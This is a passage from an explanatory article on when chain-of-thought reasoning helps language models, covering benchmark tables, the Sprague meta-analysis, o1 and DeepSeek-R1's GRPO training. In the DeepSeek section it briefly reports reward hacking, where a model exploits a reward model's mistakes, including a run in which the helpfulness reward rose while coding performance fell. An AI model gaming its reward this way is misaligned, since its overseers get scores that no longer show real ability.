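| StrategyQA | Combine facts to answer a yes/no question | 64% → 75% | 69% → 74% |
| Causal Judgement | Judge causes as most people would | 53% → 59% | 56% → 55% |
| Sports Understanding | Judge whether a sentence about sport is plausible | 74% → 79% | 70% → 75% |
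| Ruin Names | Pick the humorous edit of a name | 71% → 62% | 54% → 51% |
| Movie Recommendation | Pick the film most like four others | 63% → 53% | 66% → 60% |
| Mean of all 25 tasks | | 46% → 69% | 52% → 77% |

The averages depend heavily on the mix of tasks. Across the three arithmetic tasks, including object counting, step-by-step reasoning added about 60 points on each model. Across the four tasks that Mehrafarin and Konstas classify as causal, commonsense or knowledge tasks, it added about 3 points on LLaMA and about 1 on Qwen.

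Web of Lies is a true/false task, so LLaMA's direct score of 51% is about what guessing gives, and the model had less room to improve than on GSM8K. It gained far fewer percentage points on Web of Lies, but on both tasks the steps removed more than 80% of its errors. On StrategyQA, also true/false in this experiment, they removed about 30%. By share of errors removed, Web of Lies belongs near the top of the table with arithmetic, and StrategyQA stays in the middle.

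### What separates the tasks

The largest gains came on tasks in which each step depends on the result of the one before, as the expressivity account predicts. Direct answers to the tracking puzzles with three, five and seven objects were about as accurate as guessing, and step-by-step reasoning raised Qwen's scores to 82%, 84% and 74%. These puzzles are a wordier version of the card-rearranging task in the complexity proofs. But the proofs don't explain the failure with three objects, because composing rearrangements of three objects is in TC0. The more likely cause, as with Qwen3-32B on the rotation puzzle, is too little training in answering in one pass.

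The two tasks on which both models lost accuracy ask them to recognise something. Mehrafarin and Konstas suggest that a chain adds no useful computation when no step builds on another, and that it may talk the model out of a good first answer. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Each of the two tasks has 250 questions, which puts a standard error of about 3 points on each score. LLaMA's losses of 9 and 10 points are a little over twice the standard error of the difference, if one treats the two scores as independent, while Qwen's losses of 3 and 6 could be noise. The fact that both models fell on the same tasks makes chance a less likely explanation. (Other experiments have found much larger losses from reasoning on other tasks.)

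StrategyQA and Sports Understanding lie between these groups. Their questions need a few facts, usually two or three, and no long calculation. Gains on such questions may also depend on showing the model which facts to look up. One of Wei and colleagues' worked examples for Sports Understanding names the player's sport, then the sport of the competition, and compares the two. With such examples, the largest PaLM model's accuracy rose from 80.5% to 95.4%, above the 84% of an unaided sports enthusiast. The two small models, which were given no examples, gained 5 points. They also differ from PaLM in size and training, so the lack of examples is only one possible reason for their smaller gain.

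Logical deduction fits the pattern less well. It takes several steps, yet Qwen's gain shrinks from 12 points with three objects to 2 points with seven, even though its chains were long (426 tokens on average with seven objects). It probably differs from tracking because swaps come in a fixed order that the model only has to follow, whereas working out an order from clues can require the model to try an arrangement, find a contradiction and go back.

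Both models are small, and neither was trained to produce extended reasoning. Their short chains of reasoning show how much a model gains from carrying out steps it already knows. They probably understate the gain on puzzles that need trial and error, so the 2-point gain on logical deduction is a particularly poor estimate of what a reasoning model would gain.

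## A meta-analysis of 110 papers

Mehrafarin and Konstas tested only two small models, so their ranking of tasks may not hold for other models. Sprague and colleagues had already looked for a pattern on a much larger scale in *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. They collected other researchers' published comparisons, then ran their own on 20 datasets and 14 models.

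### What other researchers had reported

The meta-analysis started with all 4,642 papers from ICLR and two language-processing conferences in 2024. A text search found 516 that mention chain of thought at least twice. Reading these narrowed the set to 110 papers, with 1,218 comparisons of a step-by-step prompt and a direct prompt on 264 datasets. Each comparison used the same model and dataset for both prompts. Where a paper tried several prompts of either kind, the meta-analysis used the best of each. It excluded models fine-tuned to write chains of thought, systems that call external tools, and methods that sample several chains.

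They then sorted the tasks into 14 categories by description, without considering the scores. The mean gain was 14.2 points on symbolic and algorithmic tasks (such as sorting words or finding the shortest path through a graph), 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logical reasoning. Average accuracy across these three categories rose from 45.5% to 56.9%. In the other eleven, it rose from 56.1% to 56.8%.

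Researchers presumably prefer to report chain-of-thought results when the method helps, which would bias all of these averages upward. The near-zero gain in the other eleven categories is therefore more convincing than the exact size of the gains in the first three.

A few tasks outside mathematics and logic did show large gains, and Sprague and colleagues found hidden calculation in several of them. One BIG-Bench Hard task, Navigate, looks like a test of spatial reasoning but mostly requires counting steps. Each Moral Scenarios question in MMLU covers two separate situations, so the model has to judge both and combine the answers into one. These explanations are reasonable, but the researchers looked for hidden calculation only in tasks with large gains, which favours their hypothesis. Other exceptions, including a proprietary test of judging dialogues and a task in which models state how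 confident they are, had no such explanation.

### Symbolic, semi-symbolic and non-symbolic tasks

Sprague and colleagues call a problem symbolic if it maps onto a formal system that is natural and that people broadly agree on. Formally, there is a function $f$ that turns the question $q$ into an expression $S$, and a solver that turns the expression into an answer:

$$S = f(q), \qquad \hat{a} = \mathrm{solve}(S)$$

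"12 × 4" is symbolic, since the expression is already in the question and any calculator can solve it. CommonsenseQA has a non-symbolic question about where on a river someone could hold a cup upright and catch water on a sunny day. Someone could write it out in formal logic or simulate the physics, but there is no standard way to do either.

Sprague and colleagues treat the distinction as a spectrum, with semi-symbolic tasks in the middle. One example is the murder mysteries in MuSR, a set of long stories with questions. Each mystery follows a formal rule that the murderer is whoever had a motive, the means and the opportunity. But deciding whether an argument over an inheritance counts as a motive takes ordinary judgement, so $f$ has to add information that the story never states formally.

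### Results on 14 models

The models ranged from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The table gives average accuracy without worked examples in the prompt, and the share of errors removed, calculated from those averages.

| Category | Typical datasets | Direct → with steps | Gain | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical | GSM8K, MATH | 22.6% → 50.2% | 27.6 points | 36% |
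| Symbolic | BIG-Bench Hard, logic puzzles | 45.2% → 56.1% | 10.9 points | 20% |
| Knowledge | MMLU, MMLU-Pro | 73.3% → 77.5% | 4.2 points | 16% |
| Soft reasoning | MuSR, law school admission questions | 58.3% → 60.3% | 2.0 points | 5% |
| Commonsense | CommonsenseQA, StrategyQA | 74.8% → 75.7% | 0.9 points | 4% |

The largest gains were on school and competition mathematics. With step-by-step reasoning, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose from 18.5% to 85.4% on GSM8K, and GPT-4o Mini's rose from 24.3% to 69.6% on MATH. Average accuracy on CommonsenseQA fell by about one percentage point.

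The average gain for mathematics is probably too low because it includes GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options. Every model scored between 18% and 29% on it under both prompts, which is about what guessing would give. Either the questions were too hard for all 14 models or something went wrong in the setup, and the dataset could not show a gain in either case. The mean gain across the other three mathematical datasets is about 37 points.

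Step-by-step reasoning removes nearly as large a share of errors on knowledge questions as on symbolic ones, because the knowledge benchmarks MMLU and MMLU-Pro contain many questions that require calculation as well as recall.

Sprague and colleagues also tested whether chance could explain the smaller gains. They compared the two methods on 14 models and the 13 datasets in the knowledge, soft reasoning and commonsense categories, for a total of 182 comparisons. To allow for so many tests, they divided the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by 182, lowering it to 0.00027. At that threshold, 59 comparisons were still significant, including 26 on MMLU and MMLU-Pro. StrategyQA showed a consistent gain on 10 models and MuSR on 6, and the remaining significant gains were scattered across other datasets and models.

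StrategyQA is a weaker exception than the count suggests. Gemma 2 9B's accuracy rose from 66.4% to 73.7% with step-by-step reasoning, but answer extraction failed for 11.7% of its direct responses and only 0.3% of its step-by-step ones. If those failures counted as wrong answers, they could account for the whole gain. Other gains look genuine, such as Mistral 7B's rise from 55.8% to 66.1%, where extraction rarely failed under either prompt. The strongest models had little to gain, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell slightly, from 85.5% to 84.5%. Sprague and colleagues note that StrategyQA questions take several steps but each step is easy.

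MuSR is the stronger exception. Step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4o's score from 70.8% to 87.6% on the murder mysteries, and from 45.3% to 67.6% on questions about where objects are. On a third MuSR task, assigning people to jobs, it lowered Gemini 1.5 Flash's score from 55.2% to 48.8% when the prompt had no example, but raised it from 54.4% to 90.0% when the prompt included one worked example. Sprague and colleagues attribute this to the last step of the task, which is hard to describe in an instruction but clear in an example. This was the only dataset on which examples changed their conclusion, and it illustrates Jiao and colleagues' argument that examples show a model which procedure to follow.

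### The equals-sign test

To find out which MMLU questions benefit from step-by-step reasoning, Sprague and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the words in each question and its chain of thought. The classifier did no better than checking whether the question or the model's response contained an equals sign. They therefore split the questions by whether an equals sign appeared and calculated how much each group contributed to the total gain.

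The paper reports that questions with an equals sign account for "as much as 95%" of the gain on MMLU. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, gained 1.9 points overall. Questions with an equals sign made up 10.6% of the test and contributed 1.8 of those points, or 94% when calculated from unrounded figures. Accuracy therefore rose by about 17 points on those questions and about 0.1 points on the rest.

But that model's share is near the top of the range, which runs from 9.8% to 100% across the 14 models, with a median of about 62%. GPT-4o's share was 58%, and it still gained about 2 points on questions without an equals sign. Llama 2 7B had the lowest share. It was too weak at mathematics for steps to help there (its MATH score rose from 4.0% to 4.2%), so most of its gain on MMLU came from other questions. The share is also sensitive to small changes in either group of questions when the total gain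 is only two or three points.

The evidence from MMLU-Pro is stronger because the gains are larger. Items with an equals sign in the question or response made up 35–44% of the total and accounted for a median of about 89% of the gain. GPT-4o gained 17.7 points, all but 0.6 of them from these items. Business was among the subjects in which the two Llama 3.1 models gained most, because many business questions ask for calculations.

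The equals sign usually appears in the response, so the test isn't a reliable way to predict which questions need steps. It does show that a question's subject is a poor guide to whether it needs them. A medical question may require only recall, or it may require calculating a dose.

### Separating the plan from its execution

Solving a symbolic problem involves planning (working out which operations to perform on which quantities) and execution (performing them). A chain of thought usually combines the two. Sprague and colleagues separated them by having models write the plan as a formal program, then comparing different ways of executing it.

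Suppose that Courtney counted 48 people in a crowd and overstated the true number by 20%. The plan is a line of Python code that divides 48 by 1.2, and executing it gives 40. The experiment compared five conditions, all with worked examples in the prompt:

1. The model answers directly.
2. It writes the program and then states the answer immediately.
3. It writes the program and then works through it step by step.
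4. It writes the program, and an external solver runs it.
5. It writes an ordinary chain of thought.

For logic problems, the plan was a list of formal statements and the solver was a theorem prover. GSM8K-Hard is GSM8K with larger numbers. ContextHub and FOLIO are sets of logic problems in ordinary language. The scores are for Llama 3.1 70B, and the ContextHub scores are for deductive problems at the easier of two levels.

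| Dataset | Direct | Plan, then direct | Plan, then steps | Plan, then solver | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 39.1% | 42.2% | 94.7% | 94.4% | 96.1% |
| GSM8K-Hard | 12.8% | 15.8% | 49.7% | 68.0% | 47.8% |
| ContextHub | 50.0% | 53.5% | 65.5% | 91.7% | 67.5% |
| FOLIO | 69.5% | 72.9% | 73.9% | 70.0% | 72.4% |

On GSM8K, writing the program added only 3.1 points. The program already lists every operation in the right order, leaving only the arithmetic, but the model usually got the answer wrong when it had to give it immediately. Working through the same program in writing added another 52.5 points, which is the main evidence that the gain comes from execution. Wei and colleagues had seen something similar with LaMDA, which did no better on GSM8K when it wrote only an equation before answering.

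The solver's results support the same conclusion. On GSM8K-Hard, the interpreter beat the model's own working by 18 points, so the model often planned correctly but made mistakes in carrying out the plan. The solver had no advantage on GSM8K, where the arithmetic is easy, or on FOLIO, where 16.7% of the model's formal translations would not run.

The evidence that execution accounts for the benefit is weaker in logic. On the ContextHub problems in the table, Llama 3.1 8B scored 23.0% directly, 55.8% after writing a plan and 64.8% after also working through it, so the plan produced most of the improvement. GPT-4o Mini scored 44.3%, 56.2% and 63.2%. Llama's direct score was below the 33% expected from guessing among three labels, which suggests that it favoured a wrong label, and writing out the rules may simply have corrected that.

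The experiment also can't show whether a model needs to write out its plan, because every plan was written and no condition required the model to plan silently and then execute in writing. The results on GSM8K show that a written plan is not enough for good accuracy. They don't show that a model could do without one, especially on competition problems, where finding the right approach is often the hard part.

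### From prompted chains to trained reasoning

Sprague and colleagues tested models from before extended reasoning became common. When GPT-4o reasoned through MATH problems, its answer appeared after about 1,150 characters on average, roughly a long paragraph. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 write much longer chains and gain more on difficult mathematics. The small gains on other tasks might therefore reflect the limits of short, prompted chains.

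Some later results outside mathematics point in that direction. *The Metacognitive Bottleneck* (2025) tested 35 models on 201 Japanese riddles. The 19 reasoning models averaged 19.25%, and the other 16 averaged 9.42%. But the two groups contained different models, and newer models also did better, so training unrelated to reasoning could explain part of the difference. Huang and colleagues compared the same models with thinking on and off and found no significant effect on emotional support.

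Training on a task can also shrink the gain from reasoning. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* reports that an untrained Qwen3 model scored 2.69% directly and 20.06% with reasoning on a test set built by other researchers. After training on the task, the direct-answer version scored 63.43%, while four versions trained to reason first scored between 56.46% and 67.49%, so reasoning added at most about 4 points. Unusable outputs probably explain much of why the untrained scores are so low.

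Legal reasoning tests the boundary between symbolic and non-symbolic tasks, since lawyers apply explicit rules to facts that need interpretation. In *Benchmarking Multi-Step Legal Reasoning and Analyzing Chain-of-Thought Effects in Large Language Models*, Yu, Lin and colleagues (2025) built a test from 1,389 Chinese decisions on insider trading. Legal experts broke each decision into an average of about 43 elements, such as when the inside information arose and how much profit the trader made. One score, recall, is the share of these elements that a model's analysis reproduces. For a second score, another language model rates how complete and coherent the argument is.

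The ordinary prompt asked for a complete chain of reasoning, and a second prompt added a fixed sequence of steps designed by experts, from the formation of the inside information to the penalty. These steps raised recall for GPT-4o from 66.06% to 71.78%, and raised it for all four models specialised in law. But they lowered recall for QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, from 65.74% to 55.54%, and for DeepSeek-R1 from 65.81% to 58.61%. Recall fell for four of the seven reasoning models and two of the eight general models.

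Yu and colleagues conclude that an imposed structure interferes with how reasoning models have learned to reason. Their experts found misapplied law and invented details in some of the resulting analyses, which supports this conclusion. The models did better when they chose their own sequence of steps than when they followed the experts' sequence. The coherence scores are less reliable because DeepSeek-R1 judged the analyses and was also one of the models tested, and it gave its own analyses the highest score under the ordinary prompt. Legal experts agreed with its grades on 88% of a sample of 380.

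Every prompt asked for reasoning, so the experiment can't show how much reasoning improves legal analysis over direct answers. It suggests that results from prompted models may not carry over to reasoning models, even with the same prompt and task.

### Computation and memorised answers

Neither the published comparisons nor the new experiments used the same amount of computation for both prompts. With equal computation, the 0.7-point gain in the eleven other categories might disappear.

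Memorisation could bias the results in either direction. If a model has seen a benchmark's answers in training, it can repeat them without reasoning, which makes the gain from step-by-step reasoning look smaller. Sprague and colleagues argue that their conclusions hold despite this because they included small models, recent datasets and older published results, and because direct-answer scores on GSM8K-Hard were too low for models to have memorised much of it. They don't discuss whether models have also memorised worked solutions and reproduce them when asked for steps, which would make the gain look larger. The average gain was about 52 points on GSM8K and 31 on GSM8K-Hard. Memorised solutions could explain part of that difference, but so could the larger numbers in GSM8K-Hard, which make the calculations harder.

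### Open-ended and multiple-choice questions

Most of the datasets have multiple-choice or short answers, so the small gains outside mathematics might depend on the format. Sprague and colleagues checked this on two datasets and found little effect. On MuSiQue, which requires short answers that combine several facts, step-by-step reasoning brought no overall improvement. On BiGGen Bench, which requires longer responses, models wrote a plan first, and another model graded only the final response. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate of good responses rose from 79.3% to 91.4%, but Qwen 2 7B's fell from 69.9% to 46.2%, and the average improvement was small.

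Boizard and colleagues trained pairs of student models on a teacher's outputs with reasoning on and off, and found that format had a larger effect. The table shows the gain in points after training on general-purpose data.

| Student's parameters | General, open-ended | General, multiple-choice | Mathematics, open-ended | Mathematics, multiple-choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | +16.4 | −6.1 | +4.7 | +1.3 |
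| 1.5 billion | +23.5 | −0.2 | +19.6 | +14.8 |
| 3 billion | +12.5 | +3.6 | +15.5 | +10.6 |
| 7 billion | +14.0 | +5.2 | +21.3 | +21.8 |
| 14 billion | +8.1 | +8.1 | +21.1 | +14.7 |

The gain was larger on open-ended questions than on multiple-choice questions in eight of the ten comparisons. Guessing hides part of any gain on multiple-choice questions, but not enough to explain the difference on general tasks. The correction for questions with two options is to double the gain. Even that raises the 3-billion-parameter student's multiple-choice gain to only 7.2 points, compared with 12.5 on open-ended questions.

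Whether reasoning helps more on open-ended questions than on multiple-choice ones depends on the training data. When Boizard and colleagues trained student models only on mathematics, reasoning lowered scores on general open-ended questions at every model size, by between 1.6 and 23.6 points. It did less harm on general multiple-choice questions, where it raised the scores of the two largest models. Their broader claim, that format matters more than subject, concerns efficiency. In law, code and physics, reasoning came closer to justifying the extra computation on open-ended tests than on multiple-choice ones. But the paired tests differ in more than format. In code, for instance, the open-ended task is to summarize a program, while the multiple-choice test consists of exam questions.

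The gains on general open-ended tasks seem to contradict Sprague and colleagues, since these tasks are mostly reading comprehension and following instructions. But the gains may come partly from training. Reasoning traces are 5 to 20 times longer than ordinary responses, so the students trained on them saw much more text from the teacher. When Boizard and colleagues trained students on a mix of ordinary responses and 25–50% reasoning traces, the students improved substantially at mathematics while still writing short responses. Some of the benefit of training on reasoning therefore remains when a model writes out little reasoning.

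## OpenAI o1 and DeepSeek-R1

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of o1 and the first reasoning model available to the public. DeepSeek followed in January 2025 with DeepSeek-R1, which was about as accurate on mathematics. Unlike OpenAI, DeepSeek published its training method, in *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). Both companies compared their models with ones that already wrote short solutions to mathematics problems, so the comparisons show what extended reasoning adds to a short chain of thought. The gain over a direct answer would be larger.

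### o1 and GPT-4o

The scores below come from OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the announcement of o1. They are for single attempts, with o1 on its longest reasoning setting. GPQA Diamond is a subset of the GPQA science questions. The last column, calculated from the scores, shows the share of GPT-4o's errors that o1 removed.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 | Share of errors removed |
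|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% | 72% |
| MATH | 60.3% | 85.5% | 94.8% | 87% |
| GPQA Diamond, physics | 59.5% | 89.4% | 92.8% | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond, chemistry | 40.2% | 59.9% | 64.7% | 41% |
| GPQA Diamond, biology | 61.6% | 65.9% | 69.2% | 20% |
| MMLU | 88.0% | 92.3% | 90.8% | 23% |

On Codeforces, a site for programming contests, GPT-4o's rating of 808 put it in the 11th percentile of human competitors, and o1's rating of 1,673 put it in the 89th.

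The three sciences rank in the order the equals-sign test would suggest, because physics questions usually require a calculation, while many biology questions mainly require knowledge. GPT-4o scored 50.6% on the Diamond questions overall, so the chance-level GPQA scores that Sprague and colleagues recorded probably result from a fault in their setup.

On MMLU, o1 beat GPT-4o in 54 of the 57 subjects, but the average gain was under 3 points. GPT-4o was already close to the test's ceiling. o1-preview also scored 1.5 points higher than o1, so a difference of a point or two between models on this test may be unrelated to how well they reason.

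OpenAI also asked human trainers to compare anonymous responses that o1-preview and GPT-4o gave to difficult open-ended prompts. The trainers preferred o1-preview by a large margin in data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not on some natural-language tasks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, names personal writing and text editing as the areas with minimal improvement. The test measured preference rather than accuracy, so the trainers' taste in style could have affected the result.

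None of this isolates the effect of reasoning, since OpenAI has not said that it built o1 from GPT-4o. (Epoch AI considers GPT-4o the likely predecessor.)

### More computation, in sequence or in parallel

OpenAI published two graphs of o1's accuracy on AIME, one against the computation used in reinforcement learning and the other against the computation used to answer. Accuracy rises smoothly in both. The horizontal axes are logarithmic, so steps of equal length along them multiply the computation by the same factor. Suppose that going from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens of reasoning adds 6 points. If the trend continues, the next 6 points take another 2,000 tokens, and the 6 after that take another 4,000.

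The training graph shows a model getting better at reasoning. The test-time graph is better evidence about deliberation itself, because the amount of reasoning changes while the model's weights stay the same. But it doesn't show that the extra computation has to be serial, because there is no control that uses the same amount in parallel.

Guo and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1 with GPT-4o on 366 problems from mathematics contests held in 2024. R1 solved 61.8% of them, with an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem. GPT-4o solved 24.7%, with an average of 711 tokens. Taking a majority vote among 16 GPT-4o answers hardly improved its score, even though 16 answers take about 11,400 tokens, more than R1 used. On AIME 2024, a vote among 64 answers raised GPT-4o's score only from 9.3% to 13.4%.

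Guo and colleagues explain that a model can correct its mistakes within a long chain of reasoning but can't build on earlier answers when it generates each one independently. This is reasonable, but voting is also a weak way to use parallel computation, since it helps only if the right answer is the most common. If a model reaches the right answer 20% of the time and makes the same mistake 30% of the time, sampling more answers makes the mistake more likely to win the vote.

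Sampling many answers helps much more when there is a good way to select among them. OpenAI raised o1's AIME score to 93% by sampling 1,000 answers per problem and ranking them with a learned scoring function, compared with 83% for a vote among 64. OpenAI also tested a version of o1, trained further in programming, on the problems of the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. The model scored 213 points with 50 submissions per problem, which put it in the 49th percentile of contestants, and 362 points with 10,000 submissions, which was above the gold medal threshold. The comparison with GPT-4o therefore shows that voting can't replace extended reasoning on hard mathematics, but it doesn't show how much a model could achieve with many short attempts and a reliable checker.

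### Rewards that a program can check

DeepSeek first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model that had learned only to predict text. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many responses, and training makes the ones that earn higher rewards more likely. The researchers did not train the model on worked solutions beforehand. They prompted it to write its reasoning and then its answer, in separate tags.

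A program calculated the reward from two equally weighted parts. The accuracy reward depended on whether the final answer to a mathematics problem matched the reference answer, or whether code passed a set of tests. The format reward depended on whether the model put its reasoning inside the right tags. Neither part rewarded length or the quality of individual steps.

Researchers call this approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, because a program can check whether the model has earned the reward. The alternative is a reward model, a second neural network that scores responses. Guo and colleagues avoided reward models for reasoning tasks because the model being trained learns to exploit their mistakes, which is called reward hacking. They also tried scoring each step of a solution, but found it hard to define a step and judge whether it was correct.

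DeepSeek chose reasoning questions with checkable answers for training: 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 from programming contests, 8,000 on fixing bugs, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems. The researchers left out mathematical proofs because it is hard to tell whether a proof is correct.

### Group relative policy optimization

To turn rewards into changes in the model's weights, DeepSeek used an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each question $q$, the model writes a group of $G$ outputs, $o_1$ to $o_G$, and the program gives each a reward $r_i$. DeepSeek used groups of 16. The algorithm then calculates each output's advantage, which measures how much better it did than the rest of its group:

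$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose 4 of the 16 outputs are correct, and count only the accuracy reward, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct output has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If only one output is correct, its advantage is 3.87 and each of the others has an advantage of −0.26, so a rare success has a large effect. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, the rewards don't differ and the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore depends on a base model that already finds the right answer sometimes.

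The training maximises

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{ref})\Big)\right]$$

where

$$\rho_i = \frac{\pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)}{\pi_{old}(o_i \mid q)}$$

Here $\pi_{old}$ is the version of the model that wrote the outputs and $\pi_\theta$ is the version in training, so $\rho_i$ is how many times as likely the output has become. Maximising $J$ makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and outputs with a negative advantage less likely. The clip function removes the incentive to make a good output more than $1+\varepsilon$ times as likely in one update. The last term penalises moving away from a reference model $\pi_{ref}$, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. DeepSeek replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps,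 so the penalty slowed the model's change but didn't limit how much it could eventually change.

An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second large network to predict the final reward from a partly written output. This is hard when later steps in a long chain may contradict earlier ones. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, so it doesn't need the second network. When the researchers compared the two on MATH with a smaller model, carefully tuned PPO did nearly as well, so GRPO's main advantage is that it needs fewer computing resources.

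### What R1-Zero learned

Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and majority voting raised it to 86.7%. Its responses grew steadily longer, although the reward did not favour length. Accuracy on easy MATH problems soon reached 90–95% and stayed there, while accuracy on the hardest level rose from about 55% to 90%.

The reasoning also changed during training, with words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" becoming five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" was almost absent early in training and common after step 8,000. At step 8,200, DeepSeek raised the maximum response length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and response length then jumped. Some of the late improvement may therefore come from the higher limit.

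The *Nature* version of *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025) presents checking and backtracking as strategies that the model developed without human examples. However, the base model was trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, and the paper acknowledges that the training text included web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released before OpenAI released o1. After reinforcement learning, it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version, so the method can work without text from earlier reasoning models, at least on a smaller scale.

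R1-Zero's 62-point rise shows how much a model's chains of thought can improve when training rewards only the answers. It doesn't measure the benefit of reasoning over answering directly, because the prompt asked for reasoning from the first training step.

### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero was a poor product. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, and it did badly at writing and general questions. DeepSeek trained R1 in four stages to fix this:

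1. The researchers fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3-Base on thousands of examples of readable reasoning, which they had adapted from R1-Zero's correct solutions.
2. They applied reinforcement learning with the same kinds of rule-based reward, plus a reward for reasoning in one language.
3. They sampled solutions from the resulting model and kept about 600,000 correct ones, added about 200,000 examples of other tasks such as writing and translation, and fine-tuned on the whole set.
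4. They applied reinforcement learning again, with rules for checkable questions and reward models for helpfulness and safety on the rest.

The scores after each stage show what each kind of training improved. Aider-Polyglot tests code editing in several programming languages. AlpacaEval 2.0 uses another language model to compare responses to open-ended prompts and reports the score as a win rate.

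| Test | R1-Zero | After stage 1 | After stage 2 | After stage 3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 59.0% | 74.0% | 78.1% | 79.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 75.8% | 66.1% | 70.7% | 71.2% | 71.5% |
| Codeforces rating | 1,444 | 1,534 | 1,687 | 1,746 | 2,029 |
| Aider-Polyglot | 12.2% | 6.7% | 25.6% | 44.8% | 53.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 24.7% | 50.1% | 55.8% | 62.1% | 87.6% |

DeepSeek-R1's gains in two stages of training largely matched what each stage rewarded. Stage 2 rewarded correct answers and raised the model's score by 15 points on AIME, a math competition, and by about 6 on AlpacaEval. Stage 4 also rewarded responses that people would prefer, and it raised the AlpacaEval score by 25.5 points and the AIME score by less than 2.

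The reward models were also less reliable than the rules. Guo and colleagues report one run in which the helpfulness reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces fell, so they used preference rewards in only the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps.

### R1 and DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek built R1 and its ordinary chat model, DeepSeek-V3, from the same base model, so they make a better comparison than GPT-4o and o1. The table shows their scores on ten tests, along with the gain and the share of errors removed, both calculated from those scores. LiveCodeBench collects problems from programming contests, SWE-bench Verified consists of real issues in open-source software, and IF-Eval tests whether a response follows instructions about its format.

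| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Gain | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 39.2% | 79.8% | 40.6 points | 67% |
| Chinese high-school olympiad 2024 | 43.2% | 78.8% | 35.6 points | 63% |
| LiveCodeBench | 36.2% | 65.9% | 29.7 points | 47% |
| GPQA Diamond | 59.1% | 71.5% | 12.4 points | 30% |
| MMLU-Pro | 75.9% | 84.0% | 8.1 points | 34% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 42.0% | 49.2% | 7.2 points | 12% |
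| MATH-500 | 90.2% | 97.3% | 7.1 points | 72% |
| Aider-Polyglot | 49.6% | 53.3% | 3.7 points | 7% |
| MMLU | 88.5% | 90.8% | 2.3 points | 20% |
| IF-Eval | 86.1% | 83.3% | −2.8 points | −20% |

R1's score gains over V3 were almost the same on MATH-500 and SWE-bench Verified, but R1 made 72% fewer errors than V3 on MATH-500 and only 12% fewer on SWE-bench Verified. The three mathematics tests had the largest percentage reductions in errors, followed by contest programming, with practical software work near the bottom. On MMLU and MMLU-Pro, scores improved most in science and mathematics. They also improved in social science and the humanities, which surprised the researchers, who suggest that a long chain of reasoning may help the model understand the question.

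Memorised answers probably do not explain the gain in mathematics. On a 15-problem AIME exam held in 2025, after R1's release, R1 averaged 11.3 correct answers and V3 averaged 3.3. The exact gap is uncertain with so few problems, but it is no smaller than the gap on AIME 2024.

The comparison probably understates the value of extended reasoning, because V3 had already learned something from a reasoning model. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek had trained V3 partly on the outputs of an earlier version of R1, built on an older base model. However, R1 and V3 also differ in their training on general tasks, so reasoning may not explain every difference between them.

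Guo and colleagues attribute the small improvement in software engineering to R1's training. Checking a proposed change to a real program takes a long time, which slows reinforcement learning, so they did little of it on such tasks. They expected later versions to improve with more software data and with evaluations that run in the background during training. This explanation has some support, since R1's Aider-Polyglot score rose from 25.6% to 44.8% in stage 3, when the researchers added examples of practical software work. But R1 also couldn't use tools, so it couldn't run its code and get information from the result that more reasoning can't supply.

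All these scores are now out of date. OpenAI has deprecated o1 and, according to a later copy of its announcement, no longer offers o1-preview to developers. AIME 2024 has become easy for much smaller models. In He and colleagues' 2026 experiment, Qwen3-32B lost 82 points on it when filler replaced its reasoning, so its score with reasoning must have been at least 82%, higher than both o1's and R1's. Scores on MATH-500 were already near the maximum when DeepSeek released R1. In February 2026, OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified no longer measured coding ability well, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*.

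### The gain in units of training compute

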